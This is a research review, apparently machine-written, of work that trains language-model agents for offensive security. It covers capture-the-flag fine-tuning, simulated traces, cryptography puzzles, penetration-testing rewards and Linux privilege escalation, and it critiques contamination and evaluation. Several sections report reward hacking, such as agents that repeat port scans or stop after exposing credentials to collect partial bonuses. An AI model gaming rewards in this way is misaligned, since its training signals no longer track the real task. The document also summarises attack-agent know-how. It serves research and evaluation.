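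To count distinct bugs, the scoring program must still determine whether two crashes have the same cause. Brumley's team groups crashes by stack trace, so a bug like the one in mruby could count twice. A model trained on this reward might learn to use one bug to crash the program in many places instead of looking for another bug.

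## Fine-tuning on successful runs

CTF-Dojo trains only by imitation, on runs that found the correct flag. Zhuo and colleagues started from an archive of old competition challenges that Arizona State University keeps for teaching. Rebuilding one of these can take an expert an hour, so they had a language model write the set-up files. This produced 658 challenges from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025.

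Two teacher models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted each challenge six times. Together they solved 274 challenges and produced 1,006 successful traces. The researchers removed duplicates and overlong traces and kept at most two per challenge, which left 486. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on these traces for two epochs.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (192 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) | All 323 tasks |
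|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% → 53.8% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% → 71.4% | 2.6% → 5.7% | 12.5% → 17.5% | 20.1% → 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% → 83.5% | 4.7% → 10.4% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 31.9% |

Every model improved on every benchmark. The largest went from about 71 solved tasks to 103, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 32 extra solves, 16 came from InterCode-CTF, the high-school benchmark, 11 from NYU CTF Bench and five from Cybench. The model also solved more of the tasks overall than either of its teachers, which solved 30.3% and 24.5%, though DeepSeek-V3 stayed well ahead on Cybench, at 27.5%. The student could overtake its teachers because it saw only their successes.

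The conference abstract by Zhuo and colleagues reports a gain of up to 11.6 points instead of 9.9. The trained model scores 31.9% in both versions, so the starting score must differ, and an 11.6-point gain would put it at 20.3%. Remeasuring the untrained model removed about a seventh of the reported improvement.

### The guards against memorised answers

Training on the benchmarks' own challenges would be the most direct way to inflate these scores. Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges by hand because they were in the benchmarks, but kept others from the same competitions. Their training list includes 17 challenges from picoCTF, the source of InterCode-CTF. It also includes 18 from the 2017, 2020 and 2021 editions of CSAW, from which Shao and colleagues drew 86 of the NYU CTF Bench challenges.

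A missed duplicate could not have affected the results much, because a challenge enters the training data only if a teacher solved it. According to the published list, the teachers solved none of the 17 picoCTF challenges, so none of the improvement on InterCode-CTF can come from training on them. They solved nine of the 18 CSAW challenges. Even if all nine were also in the benchmark, they could explain most of the 11 extra solves there but not the overall gain. The teachers solved only three challenges from a competition and period that Cybench also draws on, all from HKCERT 2022.

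The researchers gave the teacher some published solutions as hints, so they also had to keep those solutions out of the traces. They found at least one published solution for each of 150 challenges, deleted the flags and put the rest in the teacher's prompt, with an instruction to use it without mentioning it. Hints raised Qwen3-Coder's solve rate from 23.9% to 32.5% and DeepSeek-V3's from 30.4% to 33.9%. Before training, the researchers cut the hints out of the traces. Two of the researchers then read a fifth of the traces to check that the teacher's reasoning did not repeat or paraphrase a published solution.

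This keeps the text of the write-ups away from the student, but the write-ups still influence what the teacher does. Suppose a write-up of the lamp shop mentions that the secret is in the earliest order. A teacher that has read it will buy a lamp, go straight to order number 1 and give a plausible reason for doing so. Someone checking for paraphrases would find nothing wrong, but the student learns to make the right choice without the observations that would justify it. Normann and colleagues later investigated this problem by comparing teachers with and without hidden solutions.

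Zhuo and colleagues call the write-ups crucial for training, but in their experiment on hints they only counted how many challenges the models solved with and without hints. To find out whether training on hinted traces produces a better model, they would have had to train one model with those traces and another without them.

### What the randomisation measured

The most ambitious safeguard against memorisation was to vary the targets between runs. The set-up program generated new flags where a challenge allowed it, changed port numbers, file locations, timestamps and installed packages, and added code that did nothing. In principle, this should discourage agents from relying on memorised solution steps.

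Zhuo and colleagues tested the effect of randomisation by giving both teacher models up to four attempts at each challenge. Qwen3-Coder solved 169 challenges without randomisation and 211 with it, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 156 without it and 217 with it. The researchers conclude that randomisation prevents overfitting to details of the environment and encourages strategies that transfer.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it involved no training. The teachers kept the same weights under both conditions, so they had no opportunity to overfit. The counts show that randomisation helps to collect successful runs from a wider range of challenges, which is useful, but they don't show whether a student trained on those runs does better on a new target.

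Zhuo and colleagues mention a more mundane reason for the higher counts. A language model wrote the set-up files, and some contained mistakes that made the challenge unsolvable. If the settings stay the same, the agent fails all four attempts at such a challenge, but new settings may produce a version that works.

Suppose half of all set-ups work, and a teacher has a 50% chance of solving a working one on each attempt. On a single attempt, it succeeds 25% of the time whether or not the set-up changes between attempts. Over four attempts, it solves 47% of the fixed challenges and 68% of those that get a new set-up each time, even though its skill is the same in both cases.

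The real fault rate was surely lower than half. Of the 658 challenges, 650 passed automatic checks every time, although the checks showed only that the target started and responded, not that the challenge could be solved. The reported gap widens with more attempts, as this explanation predicts, but randomised challenges also did better on the first attempt. Repeated resets cannot explain that, so something else may have contributed.

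A direct test would be to train two students on equal numbers of traces from the same challenges, one with fixed details and the other with varied ones, and compare them on unfamiliar targets. The Sokoban experiments by Lin and colleagues give some reason to expect the student trained on varied details to do better. Ports and file paths are fairly shallow details, though, and randomising them at the lamp shop would still leave the flag in order number 1.

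### Training on imaginary targets

In *Cyber-Zero*, the same team (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already trained agents without any targets. They collected 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges and had two copies of DeepSeek-V3 act out each one. One copy played the competitor and was given only the challenge description. The other played the computer and made up the output of every command. It was given the write-up and the flag, and could offer a hint when the competitor got stuck.

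The researchers kept a trace if the player submitted the right flag, the format was correct and a language model judged that the trace agreed with the write-up. This left 9,464 traces, none of which proves that an attack works, because no vulnerable program ever ran. A simulated computer with access to the answer might print the flag in response to a command that would have failed on a real one.

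Student models trained on this material did at least as well as those trained on real runs. From the smallest model to the largest, the Cyber-Zero models solved 23.2%, 29.1% and 33.4% of tasks across the three benchmarks, and the CTF-Dojo models solved 18.9%, 25.7% and 31.9%. The largest Cyber-Zero model solved about five more tasks out of 323 than the largest CTF-Dojo model.

Cyber-Zero's result makes it less likely that leftover overlap explains CTF-Dojo's. Cyber-Zero excluded whole competitions that the benchmarks draw on, rather than individual challenges, and its gains were no smaller. Memorised answers to the training challenges therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement, because remembering a challenge's flag doesn't directly help a model if that challenge isn't in the test.

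The similar scores also suggest that much of the gain doesn't depend on seeing real exploits succeed. Both training sets show how to use the agent software, which tools suit which kind of file, what to try after an error, when to submit, and common solution methods such as recovering a weak encryption key. A student model can learn all of this from a realistic imitation of a terminal session.

Each trace from a real run still appears to help more than a simulated one. After training on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's challenges, or roughly 950 traces, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 58.2% of InterCode-CTF. The CTF-Dojo model of the same size solved 71.4% after training on 486 traces. The comparison isn't exact, because CTF-Dojo had a second teacher and the two papers reported different scores for the untrained model, 55.0% and 60.4%. But those differences alone are unlikely to explain a 13-point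 lead with half the data.

Another Cyber-Zero result shows how much a score can rise when a model merely learns to operate the agent software. Cyber-Zero tested a 7-billion-parameter model that another group had fine-tuned for software engineering. The model solved nothing on any of the three benchmarks, because it had largely stopped following instructions outside its speciality. After training on the simulated traces, it solved 16.7%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model the other group had started from, solved 10.8% with no security training, so about two thirds of the gain could come from recovering abilities that the software-engineering training had damaged.

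The 32-billion-parameter pair fits the same account. The software-engineering model rose from 12.7% to 25.6%, while its more capable parent rose only from 23.2% to 27.9%, narrowing the gap between them from 10.5 percentage points to 2.3. The parent could already follow instructions and still improved, so some of what the models learned must have been specific to these tasks.

Zhuo and colleagues write that the models learned fundamental patterns of security reasoning rather than particular solutions. The exclusion of whole competitions supports the claim that the models didn't just learn particular solutions. But a total score on three benchmarks can't show that they learned security reasoning, because fluency with the tools could also raise it. The trained models kept their lead when each model had up to five attempts, so training did more than make a single attempt more reliable. However,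 Yue and colleagues needed far more than five attempts to see untrained models catch up.

### A model that learns from its own successes

A teacher model can pass on knowledge that the student lacks, which makes it harder to tell what practice alone contributes. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested self-training, which uses no teacher. It was one of five methods they used to measure how far an attacker could improve an agent with a small computing budget and no outside help.

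The researchers split the 90 InterCode-CTF tasks that still worked into 54 for training and 36 for testing, balancing the two groups by difficulty. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B attempted each training task once and solved 33. The researchers then fine-tuned it on those 33 traces, training one version for five passes through the data and another for ten.

The researchers report that the five-pass version consistently beat the original model on the test tasks, whatever the number of attempts. But their analysis of failures shows no visible benefit on a single attempt. On average, the original model failed 16.2 of the 36 tasks, the five-pass version 16.8 and the ten-pass version 16.6, and differences this small mean little in either direction. The failures may come from a separate batch of runs, since elsewhere the researchers put the original model's success rate at 58%, which would be about 15 failures.

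The ten-pass version behaved more like an agent that has memorised a few paths. It did better than the five-pass version on a single attempt at its training tasks, but its solutions became less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts on both the training and the test tasks. It also got stuck repeating the same response in 1.8 test tasks per run, compared with 0.9 for the original model, although with so few tasks the doubling could be noise.

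Even a clear gain would have shown only modest transfer. Wei and colleagues describe it as generalisation within the domain, because the training and test tasks come from the same practice site, picoCTF. They report results for the self-trained model only on InterCode-CTF. picoCTF also publishes some challenges in series. CTF-Dojo's list includes four assembly-language exercises and six "vault door" puzzles from a single year. A split by individual task can therefore put one challenge from a series in the training set and a very similar one in the test set.

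The paper's headline result, an improvement of more than 40% for under $36 of computing, came from methods other than fine-tuning. With ten attempts at each test task, the original model left only about seven tasks unsolved. It did slightly better when it could revise its own prompt after each failure. For an attacker who can retry, repeated attempts helped far more than fine-tuning on 33 successful runs.

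### Exploits without a target

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, used a much larger set of real vulnerabilities. They trained Qwen3-8B on 4,503 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, with exploits from the public collection ExploitDB. A stronger model had rewritten the exploits and added its reasoning. The trained model took a description of a known flaw and wrote a short summary and exploit code in a single response, so it was not an agent.

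The test set had 68 CVEs that were not in the training data. Of these, 46 allowed remote code execution, where an attacker makes the target run code of their choosing, and 22 were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with the published exploit and gave it up to 26 points on eight criteria, including accuracy, safety and documentation, but nobody ran the answers.

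On remote code execution, the average score rose 43%, from 6.58 to 9.38. More than half of the gain came from higher marks for avoiding harmful side effects and for instructions that would let someone reproduce the result. Accuracy in targeting the actual flaw rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. The model mostly learned to write safer and better-explained exploits, so the higher score is weak evidence that more of them would work.

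The score on path traversal fell from 13.53 to 10.18, even though path traversal was the third most common weakness in the training data, with 234 cases. Practice on a vulnerability family therefore does not necessarily improve performance on new members of it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal attacks follow simple patterns that reward memorisation, while remote code execution requires longer chains of reasoning. If so, fine-tuning may have disturbed patterns that the base model already knew. They did not test this hypothesis. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that training taught the model one way of answering. Scores on the two kinds of flaw were seven points apart before training and less than one point apart afterwards, so a uniform style may have improved the weak answers and worsened the better ones.

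Like the self-training experiment, this one did not test the model on data from outside its training source. The 68 test vulnerabilities are public, their reference exploits also come from ExploitDB, and the prompt included each flaw's catalogue number. A model that had seen the published exploit during pretraining could have used that number to recall it.

### What a gain on a public benchmark can show

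Pretraining exposure is a problem for CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero as well. The benchmark challenges all date from 2024 or earlier, and the Qwen3 models came out in 2025, so their pretraining data may have included write-ups of many of the challenges. Removing overlap with the benchmarks from the fine-tuning set doesn't remove write-ups from the pretraining data.

But the model had already read the same write-ups before fine-tuning, so its earlier score includes any help they gave. If memory accounted for the same 20 solves before and after fine-tuning, those solves add nothing to the difference between the two scores. A critic who attributes the gain to contamination therefore has to explain why memory became more useful after fine-tuning.

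This could happen in at least two ways. The simpler is that the model got better at using the tools. Suppose a model remembers the solution steps for 60 of the 323 tasks but handles the agent software so poorly that it completes only 30 of them. If training raised its completion rate to 90%, it would solve 54. That gain of 24 tasks equals three quarters of the largest CTF-Dojo model's improvement, and the model would have learned no new attack. The software-engineering models show that poor handling of the tools can lower a score by at least this much.

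Training may also make the model more likely to retrieve what it remembers. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in mathematics, but they used reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to imitation. The traces in CTF-Dojo also don't clearly teach recall unless many of them contain it. The researchers selected traces only by whether they produced the correct flag, so it is hard to rule out that many do.

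Remembered flags are a less likely explanation than remembered steps. Milner et al. and Benkraouda et al. both found very few remembered flags in models much more capable than these. A half-remembered method is harder to detect and probably more common. It is also hard to separate from legitimate knowledge, because an agent that remembers how a particular cipher was broken in 2019 can use that method on the next system with the same cipher.

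The before-and-after gains are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning makes these models solve more challenges, including some from competitions absent from the fine-tuning data, but weak evidence about how much of that improvement would remain on a challenge that nobody has written about. Zhuo and colleagues propose testing agents on live competitions, which would measure this if they entered both the trained and the untrained model.

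Such a test would need several hundred new challenges to distinguish reliably between success rates of about 5% and 10%. The largest CTF-Dojo model improved by about that much on the university-level benchmark, from 4.7% to 10.4%. The five competitions that Lee and colleagues entered supplied 176 challenges. Easier challenges would help, because change can be measured more precisely when a model solves half of them than when it solves a twentieth. Running several attempts at each challenge would also help.

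## Reinforcement learning on puzzles and simulated networks

A challenge generator can supply as many new challenges as a test needs, each with an unpublished flag. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) built one called Random-Crypto and trained a small model on its puzzles, as described in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*.

### Puzzles with random keys

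Random-Crypto covers 50 types of cryptographic puzzle, from simple letter substitutions to flawed uses of modern encryption. Its generator picks a type, draws random parameters such as the key, encrypts a random flag and adds a short story written by a language model. Because the flag is random, no agent can recall it. For the simplest puzzles, a memorised solve path is also a reusable technique, because a script that decodes one Base64 message can decode any other.

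The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on 1,700 easy puzzles, with eight runs per puzzle. The model could run Python code up to four times in a run. The reward was 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.1 for an answer in the required format and 0.2 for a valid tool call. The reward for code that ran without an error was 0.3 in the paper's first version, from June 2025, and 0.5 in the August revision.

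One model trained with hints, one trained without them, and one had hints for roughly the first half of training. The table shows the August results. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

| Training | Random-Crypto | picoCTF (120 challenges) | AICrypto (135 multiple-choice questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| With hints | 90% | 18% | 4% |
| Without hints | 88% | 8% | 3% |
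| Hints at first, then none | 90% | 18% | 19% |

The paper gives the starting score for Random-Crypto as 35% in the introduction but 10% in the tables. The project page, *Random-Crypto* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025), also gives 10%. The 35% comes from the June version, which reported the effect of training only for the easy puzzles. The percentages in that version fit a set of 17 puzzles, of which the untrained model solved six. The 10% fits five solved out of all 50 test puzzles. The choice of puzzles can't fully explain the gap, because a model that solves six easy puzzles should solve at least six overall. The two figures probably come from separate runs or different prompts. The picoCTF baseline is also inconsistent, since the table implies 7% but the text gives 10%.

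The June and August versions differ more on training without hints. It raised the score from six to seven of the 17 easy puzzles in June, and from five to 44 of 50 in August. The August version rewarded working code more heavily, which may have contributed to the difference, but a result that changes this much between versions needs replication.

Counting the best of eight attempts also makes the trained model look more reliable than it is. After training with hints, it solved only 14% of the puzzles in five or more of the eight attempts, up from 2%. Together, the two measures imply that between 18% and 52% of single attempts succeeded, compared with 2% to 6% before training, so the success rate at least tripled.

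If the August test did use all 50 puzzles, some of the improvement carried over to puzzle types absent from training. At most 18 of the 50 types were easy, so at least 27 of the 45 puzzles the model solved were medium or hard.

### Waiting for the code to run

That transfer is less surprising given how the untrained model failed. It would write a Python script and make up a flag in the same message. The made-up flag ended the run before the script's output came back, even when the script would have found the right answer. Learning to wait for the output could therefore help a model a lot on any cipher.

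In the June reward curves, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.9. The share of valid tool calls stayed at about 95%, while working code rose from 39% to 56% and correctly formatted answers from 40% to nearly 80%. At the June rates, the small bonuses for working code and correct formatting account for only about 0.09 of the increase, so most of the remaining 0.21 must have come from finding more flags.

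But the model could have found more flags without learning anything new about ciphers. Solving a puzzle usually requires both working code and a correctly formatted answer. If the two were independent, the share of runs with both would have risen from about 16% to 45%, nearly threefold. The reward for correct flags in the August curves also rose about threefold. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different versions of the paper, but it shows that better handling of code and answers could account for the whole rise.

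With no special training, OpenAI's o3 solved 32% of these puzzles without Python and 92% with it. This suggests that running code helps a lot, though o3 also had a larger token limit when it could do so. Muzsai and colleagues attribute their own model's gains to more reliable tool use and better code.

The model therefore probably learned mainly to run its code and read the output before answering. It may also have learned to write better decryption scripts, which would be closer to cryptanalysis. To separate these effects, the researchers could have given the untrained model a harness that ignores any flag submitted before the code has run. Any advantage the trained model still had would have come from something other than waiting for the code to run.

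The tests on outside material don't settle the question. In 95 of the 120 picoCTF challenges, the agent needed files such as programs, images or network recordings, which it could not handle well. The model trained with hints solved about 22 challenges in total, so it may have solved most of the 25 that didn't need such files. The model trained without hints did almost as well as that model on Random-Crypto but gained only about one percentage point on picoCTF, so a high score on generated puzzles doesn't guarantee transfer to challenges written by people. The June version used only eight picoCTF cryptography puzzles, and its reported gain of 13 points came from solving one more puzzle.

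The multiple-choice questions from *AICrypto* are an even weaker test of cryptography. Each has four to eight options, and 118 of the 135 have a single right answer. Random guessing, with eight tries per question, would get at least 57% of them right at least once. The untrained model scored 4% and the best trained model 19%, so the scores mostly reflect whether a model gives an answer in a usable form. Muzsai and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model that started with hints adapted better to an unfamiliar format. They don't break down the results on either outside test by category, so the results don't show whether the gains came from simple encodings or from modern encryption.

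### Walkthroughs, then live practice

Random-Crypto has no target machine to attack. In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a penetration-testing agent in two stages, both with GRPO, starting from the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

The first stage used more than 500 walkthroughs of practice machines from sites such as Hack The Box and VulnHub, split into about 14,000 steps. Each step contained an expert's command and its output, and a language model added a plausible thought before each command. The model being trained received everything up to a given step and had to produce the next thought and command. Its reward was 1.0 for matching the expert's command exactly, less for a close match, and up to 0.8 for following the required layout and numbering the step correctly.

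No target ran during this stage, so the reward measured how closely the agent followed the walkthrough, not whether its attack worked. Suppose a walkthrough of the lamp shop goes straight from the agent's own receipt to order number 1. An agent that first requests order 4016, to test whether the server checks ownership, would get a lower reward than one that goes straight to order 1, as the expert did. This kind of reinforcement learning can reward a memorised solve path even more directly than flag matching does.

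In the second stage, the agent attempted InterCode-CTF challenges in a live environment, with four runs per challenge and eight turns per run. It earned a reward of 1.0 for the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that ran successfully. It lost 0.1 for a failed command and 0.2 for ending with a wrong flag. The researchers tested each stage separately, giving the agent three attempts per task.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
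|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% (1 task) | 7.5% (3 tasks) |
| Supervised fine-tuning on walkthroughs | 3.0% (1) | 7.5% (3) |
| GRPO on walkthroughs | 9.1% (3) | 12.5% (5) |
| GRPO on live challenges | 9.1% (3) | 10.0% (4) |
| GRPO on both | 24.2% (8) | 15.0% (6) |

AutoPenBench is a set of penetration-testing tasks that range from simple exercises to real, publicly known vulnerabilities. The gain of seven tasks there is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain of three on Cybench could easily be. Kong and colleagues conclude that the two stages reinforce each other. The AutoPenBench results fit this conclusion, since each stage alone added two tasks and both together added seven, but a single training run and 33 tasks are weak evidence that the stages interact.

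The agent seems to have got better at finishing attacks. On AutoPenBench, the number of tasks it completed rose from one to eight, while the share of intermediate steps it completed rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%. But it may also have found routes that the benchmark's list of steps doesn't cover, so that share could understate what it learned.

Supervised training on the same walkthroughs solved no extra tasks, which seems to favour reinforcement learning, though the gap between the two methods is only two tasks on each benchmark. According to the survey by He and colleagues, another group fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 1,000 penetration-testing walkthroughs and more than doubled its AutoPenBench score, to 72.72%. That model was four times as large, so the results aren't directly comparable, but its improvement shows that training on walkthroughs can help a great deal.

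Kong and colleagues report no check for overlap between their training and test material. None of the training challenges comes from AutoPenBench or Cybench by name, since InterCode-CTF draws on picoCTF. The walkthroughs are a greater concern because Hack The Box also ran one of the competitions that Cybench draws on, and a practice machine may contain the same public vulnerability as an AutoPenBench task. If so, the agent could have seen the full attack, with the expert's exact commands, during the first stage. Applying it to a different machine would still take some skill, but less than attacking a weakness absent from the walkthroughs. Searching for shared vulnerabilities and separately scoring the tasks that have no match would show how much this matters.

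### When partial rewards replace the goal

Both projects rewarded agents for intermediate steps. Agents can learn to pursue such rewards for their own sake, as Yao and colleagues found with terminal agents. When Muzsai and colleagues first tried training on harder puzzles, the model settled into collecting the superficial rewards instead of solving the puzzles, so they restricted training to easy ones. They also deducted reward when the model answered immediately after a tool call without using the output.

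GRPO makes this problem worse because it scales rewards by how much they vary within a group. Suppose all eight runs at a hard puzzle fail to find the flag, but one earns an extra 0.1 for formatting its answer correctly. That run gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as if it alone had found the flag. On puzzles the model can't yet solve, training therefore reinforces good formatting as strongly as it would a solution. Making the bonuses smaller doesn't help in such a group, because the scaling cancels the change.

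The reward in Pentest-R1's second stage had a similar weakness. Eight harmless commands that run successfully earn 0.8, nearly as much as a flag. An agent that captures the flag on its first turn earns 1.0, while one that runs seven harmless commands first earns 1.7. The reward therefore favoured longer runs, and would have done so more strongly with a higher turn limit. Normann and colleagues instead gave a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. There is no sign that the Pentest-R1 agent learned to pad its runs, and it used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench than the untrained model.

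In a student project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, an agent did find such openings. The students trained a Qwen3.5-9B attacker against a defender on a network of four vulnerable machines. At first, they gave the attacker a bonus for every valid command, and it scanned ports over and over. They cut that bonus and penalised repeated scans. The attacker then learned to collect a separate bonus for exposing login details and stop there, without using the details to log in. It captured a root flag, which requires full control of a machine, only after the students removed that second bonus.

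Removing nearly all the partial rewards didn't work either, because the model soon began to write malformed commands. The final design rewarded each new stage of the attack only once and kept a very small bonus for valid commands. The trained attacker exposed login details in 71% of episodes and captured a user's flag in 21%, compared with 5% and 2% for the untrained model. It captured one root flag in the whole run.

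These results come from a course project with one training run, and the students tuned the rewards heavily. They also measured success on the four machines used for training, so the attacker could have memorised a path through that network. The results are still instructive because the average reward was misleading in both directions. The successful attacker's average was lower than the untrained model's because it gave up safe scans for difficult attacks that often failed. A smaller model's average rose steadily even though it rarely got beyond scanning.

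Badly chosen rewards are one of several methodological problems in this field. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security and found an average of 5.8 such problems per paper. In about a third of the papers, the simulated task misrepresented the real one to some degree or broke the assumptions of the learning method. In one of their examples, a defender earns high rewards by locking every account, which stops intruders but makes the network useless. Most of the agents they reviewed were not language models, but the same mistake is possible with any agent trained on a reward.

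### A network with new addresses

Unlike these training projects, *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) changed one detail of a familiar target, a simulated company network, and left everything else the same. The attacker starts on an employee's machine and has 100 actions to find and break into the server that holds valuable data, then copy the data to a computer outside the network. The researchers made six versions of the network that differed only in the machines' numerical addresses, trained agents on five and tested them on the sixth.

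| Agent | How it works | Wins on the new addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any valid action | 6.0% |
| DDQN | Ordinary reinforcement learning, addresses included in its input | 0% |
| DQN (two versions) | Ordinary reinforcement learning, addresses removed from its input | 2.1% and 3.1% |
| Reptile | Same input as DQN, with practice on the new network before the test | 2.8% |
| MAML | Same input as DQN, with a different method of adapting through practice | 40.0% |
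| LLM-BERT | A language model analyses the situation and small trained models choose the action | 51.6% |
| Conceptual | Reinforcement learning on machines' roles instead of their addresses | 65.5% |
| ReAct | A prompted language model with no training on these networks | 95.1% |

DDQN is the clearest example of a policy tied to memorised addresses. It won every game in the five training networks and none in the sixth, although the same attack would have worked there. In its internal representations, identical situations with four different sets of addresses formed four separate clusters, so the agent treated a renumbered network as a new one.

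The paper is inconsistent about DDQN's training results, as a later passage says that DDQN won no games on a familiar network either. One possible explanation is that DDQN trained on the five networks one after another and forgot the earlier ones. If so, it would have won on each network while training there and lost when it returned. It would still have learned a separate routine for each set of addresses, but the researchers don't propose or test this explanation.

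Ordinary reinforcement learning still failed here when the addresses were hidden, so memorised addresses can't be the whole explanation. DQN received 12 features for each possible action, such as how many services a machine runs and whether the attacker already controls it, and none was an address. The simpler version won 25% of games when it was trained and tested on one network, but only 2% on the new addresses after training on five networks, which was worse than random choice.

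The conceptual agent did much better because it replaced each address with a description, such as an internal machine that accepts remote logins, and learned which actions to take for each description. The strategy it learned transfers, but the researchers had told it which details to ignore by writing the rules that turn addresses into descriptions. They also wrote rules that remove pointless actions. The agent needed 331,000 practice games.

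The language model, gpt-oss-120b, won 250 of 263 games (95%) by reading the current state of the network and reasoning about what to do next. Twelve of its 13 losses came from repeated invalid actions. It could work with new addresses because it read them afresh each time. Nobody trained it on these networks, so its win rate reflects the existing ability of a large pretrained model rather than any gain from security training.

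Most of the trained agents in this study aren't language models, so their failures aren't evidence that a fine-tuned language model would also memorise addresses. The closest case is LLM-BERT, in which gpt-oss-120b writes an analysis of the situation, but small language models choose the action and fill in the addresses. Lukáš and colleagues fine-tuned these small models on the ReAct agent's actions in the five training networks. LLM-BERT won 52.2% of games on a familiar network and 51.6% on the new one, so changing the addresses made almost no difference.

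That result fits the earlier evidence that models trained by imitation generalise better when the details in their examples vary. Five sets of addresses may have been enough to teach the small models to copy an address from the analysis instead of remembering one. Another possible explanation is that the large model's analysis did most of the adapting. Training the same small models on a single set of addresses would show which explanation is right. Either way, the small models won barely half their games in either network, far fewer than the agent they had learned from.

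## An experiment with leakage controls: Linux privilege escalation

Normann and colleagues changed more than network addresses between training and testing in a study published in March 2026 and later revised. They trained a language model on practice machines generated from templates, with one set of details for training and another for validation, and then tested it on 12 machines from an existing benchmark. They also left one of the benchmark's vulnerability families out of training. Their study is therefore the most direct test so far of whether a fine-tuned security agent learns reusable exploits.

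### From an ordinary account to root

A Linux computer has an administrator account called root, which can read and change everything on the machine. An attacker who breaks in usually starts with an ordinary account. Gaining root access from there is called privilege escalation, and it often depends on an administrator's mistake, such as leaving root's password in a file that any user can read.

The agent starts each run logged in as an ordinary user. It has one tool for running commands and another for testing whether a username and password work. A round is one model response and all the tool calls in it, and the agent can make many calls at once. The harness checks for success using a file that only root can read, which contains a new random secret in every run.

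The final test comes from *LLMs as Hackers* by Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), two of whom also worked on the new study. It has 12 scenarios, each a machine with a single planted weakness, and professional penetration testers got root on 75% of them. The weaknesses are all well known, which fits how penetration testers describe their work. In earlier interviews, penetration testers told two of the researchers that they never look for undiscovered flaws when they attack company networks, because they don't have time.

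The table lists the ten families that Normann and colleagues generated for training, followed by the two kinds of weakness that appear only in the final test.

| Family | Weakness | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Program that runs as root | Any user can misuse one of the program's ordinary features | 1 |
| Restricted administrator rights | The user may run one such program as root | 1 |
| Special program privileges | A program holds one of root's powers | 0 |
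| Password in command history | An old command contains a password | 1 |
| Password in a file | A document or settings file contains a password | 2 |
| Reused password | Root has the same password as the user | 1 |
| Weak password | Root's password is easy to guess | 1 |
| Unsafe scheduled backup | A root job mishandles file names that the user controls | 1 |
| Writable scheduled script | The user can edit a script that root runs regularly | 1 |
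| Reused login key | A key on the machine also opens root's account | 1 |
| Unrestricted administrator rights (not in training) | The user may run any command as root | 1 |
| Docker group (withheld from training) | The user controls software that can reach the whole machine | 1 |

The generator varied usernames, passwords, file locations, file contents and the names of keys and services. Training and validation drew on separate pools of values. For example, passwords could be in any of 24 files during training and in any of three others during validation. An audit found no overlap between the pools.

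The researchers also removed the final test's passwords, file names and vulnerable programs from the generator, then scanned every training trace for them and found none. They chose the training data, reward, prompt and final model using only validation results, so they could not have tuned any of these to the 12 scenarios.

### Demonstrations from a teacher that knows the answer

The student was Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model that can run on one consumer graphics card. For the supervised stage, the teacher, a larger model called DeepSeek V4 Flash, attacked the practice machines and supplied 2,000 successful traces for each of six training sets. For three of the sets, the teacher received a hidden solution, which the researchers removed before training. For the other three, it saw only what the student would see. In each group of three, the researchers kept the teacher's full reasoning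 in one set, had it shortened in another, and deleted it from the third.

They trained a copy of the student on each set and ran each copy 500 times on validation machines. The table shows how often each one got root within 20 rounds.

| Reasoning in the traces | Teacher saw a solution | Teacher saw no solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

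The best student was trained on the full reasoning of a teacher that was not given the solution. It scored eight points higher than the guided version, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Random variation in training is also unlikely to explain the gap, since the score varied by only about 0.8 points when the researchers repeated the chosen supervised training with three random seeds.

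As with CTF-Dojo's hinted traces, a teacher given the solution can skip the search that would justify its choices. If it isn't given the solution, it has to search, and the student can imitate that search on any machine.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, gives a general version of this argument. The more hidden information presupposes the solution, the more likely the student is to memorise it rather than learn from it. The review also cites earlier work showing that imitating a teacher who acts on hidden information can produce provably poor strategies.

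But Normann and colleagues also switched the teacher's extended thinking off when it had the solution and on when it didn't. Retaining full reasoning therefore added about 400 tokens to the average guided trace and about 1,400 to the average unguided one. The students of the unguided teacher had far more reasoning to learn from, which could explain much of the eight-point gap.

Traces with no reasoning give a somewhat fairer comparison, although thinking may still have improved the unguided teacher's actions. The unguided student led by only five points at 20 rounds, which could be due to chance. With 60 rounds, its lead grew to nine points (61.0% against 52.0%), which is unlikely to be chance. The extra rounds turned 23 of the unguided student's failed runs into successes, but only three of the guided student's. This fits the idea that unguided traces teach a student to recover from dead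 ends. However, the pattern isn't consistent, because the two students trained on short reasoning each gained only one success from the extra rounds.

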